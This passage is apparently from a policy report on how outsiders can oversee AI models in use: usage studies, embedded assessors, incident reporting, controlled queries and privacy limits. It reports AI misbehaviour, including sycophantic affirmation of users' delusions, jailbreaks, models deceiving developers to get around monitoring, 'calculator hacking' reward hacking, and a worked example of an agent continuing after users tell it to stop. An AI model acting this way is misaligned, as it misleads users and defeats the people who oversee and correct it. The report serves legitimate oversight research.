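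*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Claude might distort people's beliefs or take over their personal decisions. The researchers used Anthropic's Clio on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The larger model found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these cases, Claude had usually agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as that an intelligence service was following them.

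Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more thumbs-up ratings from users than the average conversation. A provider that judged its model by customer satisfaction could therefore miss this problem or make it worse.

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to studying one conversation at a time, so they couldn't see whether a user's beliefs changed over several weeks. To find that out, Anthropic would have to link a person's conversations, as it does when it looks for misuse.

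In an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues used similar methods to examine which values Claude expresses. From a set of 700,000 conversations, they analysed about 308,000 that involved matters of opinion. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in about 3% of these. A few small clusters in which Claude expressed values such as "dominance" probably came from jailbreaks, so the researchers also found evidence of failing safeguards while studying the model's behaviour.

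Researchers can also ask people to share their conversations. A Stanford collection contains 4,761 conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm, according to *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026). Researchers can use these conversations to study how a harmful exchange develops over time, which Sharma and colleagues could not do, but they can't estimate how common such harm is from only 19 people who all reported it.

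In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) propose measuring only the model's side of the conversation. They built detectors for eight behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm, such as claiming to be conscious or asking a user to stay because the model would be lonely. They tested the detectors on artificial conversations and research collections, not on Microsoft's own traffic. In 705 conversations from the Stanford participants, most of these behaviours were about four to seven times as likely as usual to appear in a reply if the model's previous reply contained the same behaviour. They warn that a detection isn't evidence that the user came to harm, and that nobody should use it to judge a particular person.

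Leaving out users' messages only partly protects their privacy, because replies often repeat what the user wrote. If someone asks how to tell their husband about an HIV test, the reply will probably mention both the husband and the test. The measured rate of risky replies also depends heavily on the detector. On the same 10,066 WildChat replies, four versions of the detector flagged between 0.4% and 3.8%. If a provider reports that 1% of a model's replies are risky, an overseer needs to know how the provider counted them.

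### Four routes for outsiders

Researchers at the big companies chose the research question in all of these studies except Stanford's. The table compares four ways for outsiders to get evidence about models in use.

| Route | What the overseer sees | What users are exposed to | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's published totals | rates and descriptions that the provider selects | little, if groups are large | anything the law doesn't make it publish |
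| Assessors inside the company | models, tests, training records and monitoring systems | little, unless assessors also read customers' conversations | access it hasn't agreed to, and confidential evidence |
| Incident reports to regulators | accounts of serious cases | a regulator may learn what the people involved wrote | incidents it judges too minor to report |
| Controlled queries by researchers | answers to approved questions | little from one total, more as queries add up | data it can show to be too sensitive |

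#### Published totals

Provider-published figures are cheap and can cover millions of users. Anthropic publishes risk reports every three to six months, which outside parties review. It also regularly publishes studies of how people use Claude at work. Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as OpenAI did with its calculator-hacking forecast and Anthropic did with the thumbs-up ratings. But readers can't tell which studies a company decided not to publish.

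#### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR, which tests the abilities and risks of AI models, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz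 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

OpenAI keeps considerable control over the assessment. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can disclose which requests OpenAI refused, and it will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

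Apollo Research can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

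The terms are still better than some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. Under the new agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for confidential material to be redacted, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common practice for security flaws and seems fair if it has a firm limit.

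These first assessments cover training and OpenAI's internal use of its models. They therefore don't expose customers, but the assessors probably won't learn how often customers misuse the models or how often a safeguard blocks the wrong person. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

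#### Incident reports

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer need only describe briefly what happened. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

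The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help show they comply with the AI Act, asks for much more detail. Signatories must make a first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They describe the victims or affected group, the chain of events and the inputs that led to the model's output, except what other EU law requires them to redact. A user's prompts could therefore reach a regulator even if the user was the victim.

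Incident reports are the best of the four routes for rare, severe failures, which a random sample would probably miss. They are a poor guide to how common a problem is, because a company that doesn't look for a kind of failure will have none to report. If one company files ten reports and another files two, the first could have a worse model, more customers or better detection.

#### Controlled queries

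Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets academics use data from very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search, to study risks to society. A national regulator first checks that the researchers are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it for their planned research. The regulator then orders the platform to give them access, which may be through a secure system from which they can't copy the data.

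The platform can ask the regulator to change the request only if it doesn't have the data or if giving access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator makes the decision, so the platform can't refuse a request just to avoid embarrassment.

A law similar to Article 40, which wasn't written for model APIs, could let an approved researcher query a provider's logs and receive only totals. Anthropic's pilot, in which outside researchers query Claude's traffic through Clio, shows that this is feasible. But the pilot is voluntary, whereas Article 40 lets a regulator compel access.

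### Telling oversight from surveillance

Trask and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, argue that people often give up more privacy than a question requires. Someone who needs one fact receives a whole file, which could answer a thousand other questions, and can then copy it. Structured transparency means arranging access so that people can use information for an agreed purpose and no other. It has five parts, which would work as follows if a regulator queried a provider's logs:

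- Input privacy: a program analyses the conversations without showing them to the regulator.
- Output privacy: nobody can work out from the answer what a particular person wrote.
- Input verification: the regulator can confirm that the logs are genuine and complete.
- Output verification: the regulator can confirm that the approved program produced the answer.
- Flow governance: agreed rules determine who can change any of this, so that no one can do so alone.

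Input verification is the hardest part. A provider could omit the logs from its worst week, and hardware that proves which program ran can't prove that the logs were complete. An inspector would have to compare the logs with other records, such as the number of requests the provider billed for.

These five parts control how information moves, but a government could use the same tools to search for its critics. A definition of oversight therefore also has to cover the question itself. A request counts as oversight if:

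1. It asks about the system and not about a person.
2. It comes from someone with a public mandate or an approved research plan.
3. Nobody may reuse the data or the answer for another purpose, such as banning users or training models.
4. Every access leaves a record that an outside auditor checks.
5. The provider and the overseer delete the underlying data by a fixed date.

A request that fails the first test is surveillance even if it passes the other four, though it may be lawful and well supervised. By this standard, most of the usage monitoring described so far is surveillance, including the kind that catches people building weapons. The word describes what the monitoring does, and the monitoring can still be justified.

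### The same logs, two questions

A regulator might want to know how often an AI agent carried on with a task, such as deleting files or sending emails, after a user told it to stop. The regulator would first have to define the event, for instance by counting any new command the agent started but not one that was already running.

Suppose that users told the agent to stop in 2 million sessions last quarter, and that it disobeyed in 400 of them, or 0.02%. The provider's detector catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. It therefore raises 360 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, a flag rate of 0.118%. If the provider simply reported that rate, the agent would look six times as disobedient as it is. The regulator can correct for the detector's errors:

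true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

= (0.00118 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.0002, or 0.02%.

The correction works only if the error rates are right. If the detector really flagged 0.11% of innocent sessions, the same formula would give 0.031%, which is more than 50% above the true figure. One remedy is for authorised reviewers to read 300 randomly chosen flagged sessions. They would find that about 15% had been flagged correctly, give or take four percentage points, which is precise enough for most decisions. Even answering a question about the system as a whole may therefore require someone to read some private conversations.

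The request can pass all five tests. It concerns the agent, the regulator has a mandate, and the law could bar the provider from punishing users for anything the reviewers read. An auditor could check the record of those 300 sessions, and the provider could delete the flags once the regulator had accepted the total.

Now the regulator asks who the users were. The provider could answer using the same logs and detector, but it would have to name up to 2,360 people. In about 2,000 of the sessions, the agent had done nothing wrong. In the other 360, the agent had disobeyed its user, so those users were more likely to be victims than suspects.

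The regulator might have a good reason to ask, such as finding people who lost files, but the provider could instead notify the affected users and let them decide whether to contact the regulator. If the regulator suspects that some users provoked the behaviour to attack someone, it is investigating people and should need the same legal authority the police would need.

Some questions fall between these two versions because they look statistical but aren't, such as the total in one small hospital. Someone could get the same number by subtracting a city's total without that hospital from its total with it. Both totals look harmless, so whoever approves the queries has to consider them together or require the noise that differential privacy adds.

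### Would the limits hold?

Many privacy scholars doubt that such limits survive once the data exist. In 2020, Singapore's government told people that it would use its TraceTogether app only to trace contacts of COVID-19 patients. In January 2021, it acknowledged that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited this to serious crimes such as murder, but people had already joined because of the original promise. Similarly, the court order to keep deleted chats forced OpenAI to break its promise to delete them.

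Scholars have raised doubts about each of the main protections. In *Broken Promises of Privacy* (2010), Paul Ohm reviewed cases in which researchers identified people in supposedly anonymous data, and argued that no useful dataset can be perfectly anonymous. This is a fair objection to relying on software that strips names from conversations. Ari Waldman argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) that companies often turn privacy duties into paperwork. A provider could log every access and pass every audit without refusing a single request. Michael Veale, writing about contact-tracing apps in 2020, warned that encryption can keep data confidential and still leave a company in control of what the system does. A company with that control could make a detector for disobedient agents look for users who criticise a government by changing a few instructions.

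People who favour outside access reply that without it, the public must take the companies' word. Nearly every figure in the debate about usage monitoring, from the number of distillation accounts to the number of mistaken bans, comes from a company with an interest in it. Companies can also use privacy as an excuse. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site, and cited a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission said publicly that the agreement did not require Facebook to do this.

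Both sides have a point, but they often argue about different amounts of data. A provider has to search most of its traffic and link it to accounts to catch an abuser, but it can measure how often a model misbehaves from a random sample that isn't linked to accounts. A service with 100 million conversations a day has about 9 billion in a quarter. A random sample of 1 million, or one in 9,000, would contain about 350 cases of a behavior as common as calculator hacking was, which is enough to estimate its rate to within about 11%. The need for oversight is therefore a weak argument for keeping everyone's conversations.

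It is a better argument for keeping that sample for a while. A provider could count known problems as they happen and delete the text at once, but it couldn't later count a problem nobody had thought of. Because OpenAI still had suitable older conversations, Williams and colleagues could show that their method would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release.

The sample would need a firm deletion date, because a court or government can later lift a ban on reuse or change who may request the data, but it can't recover deleted conversations.
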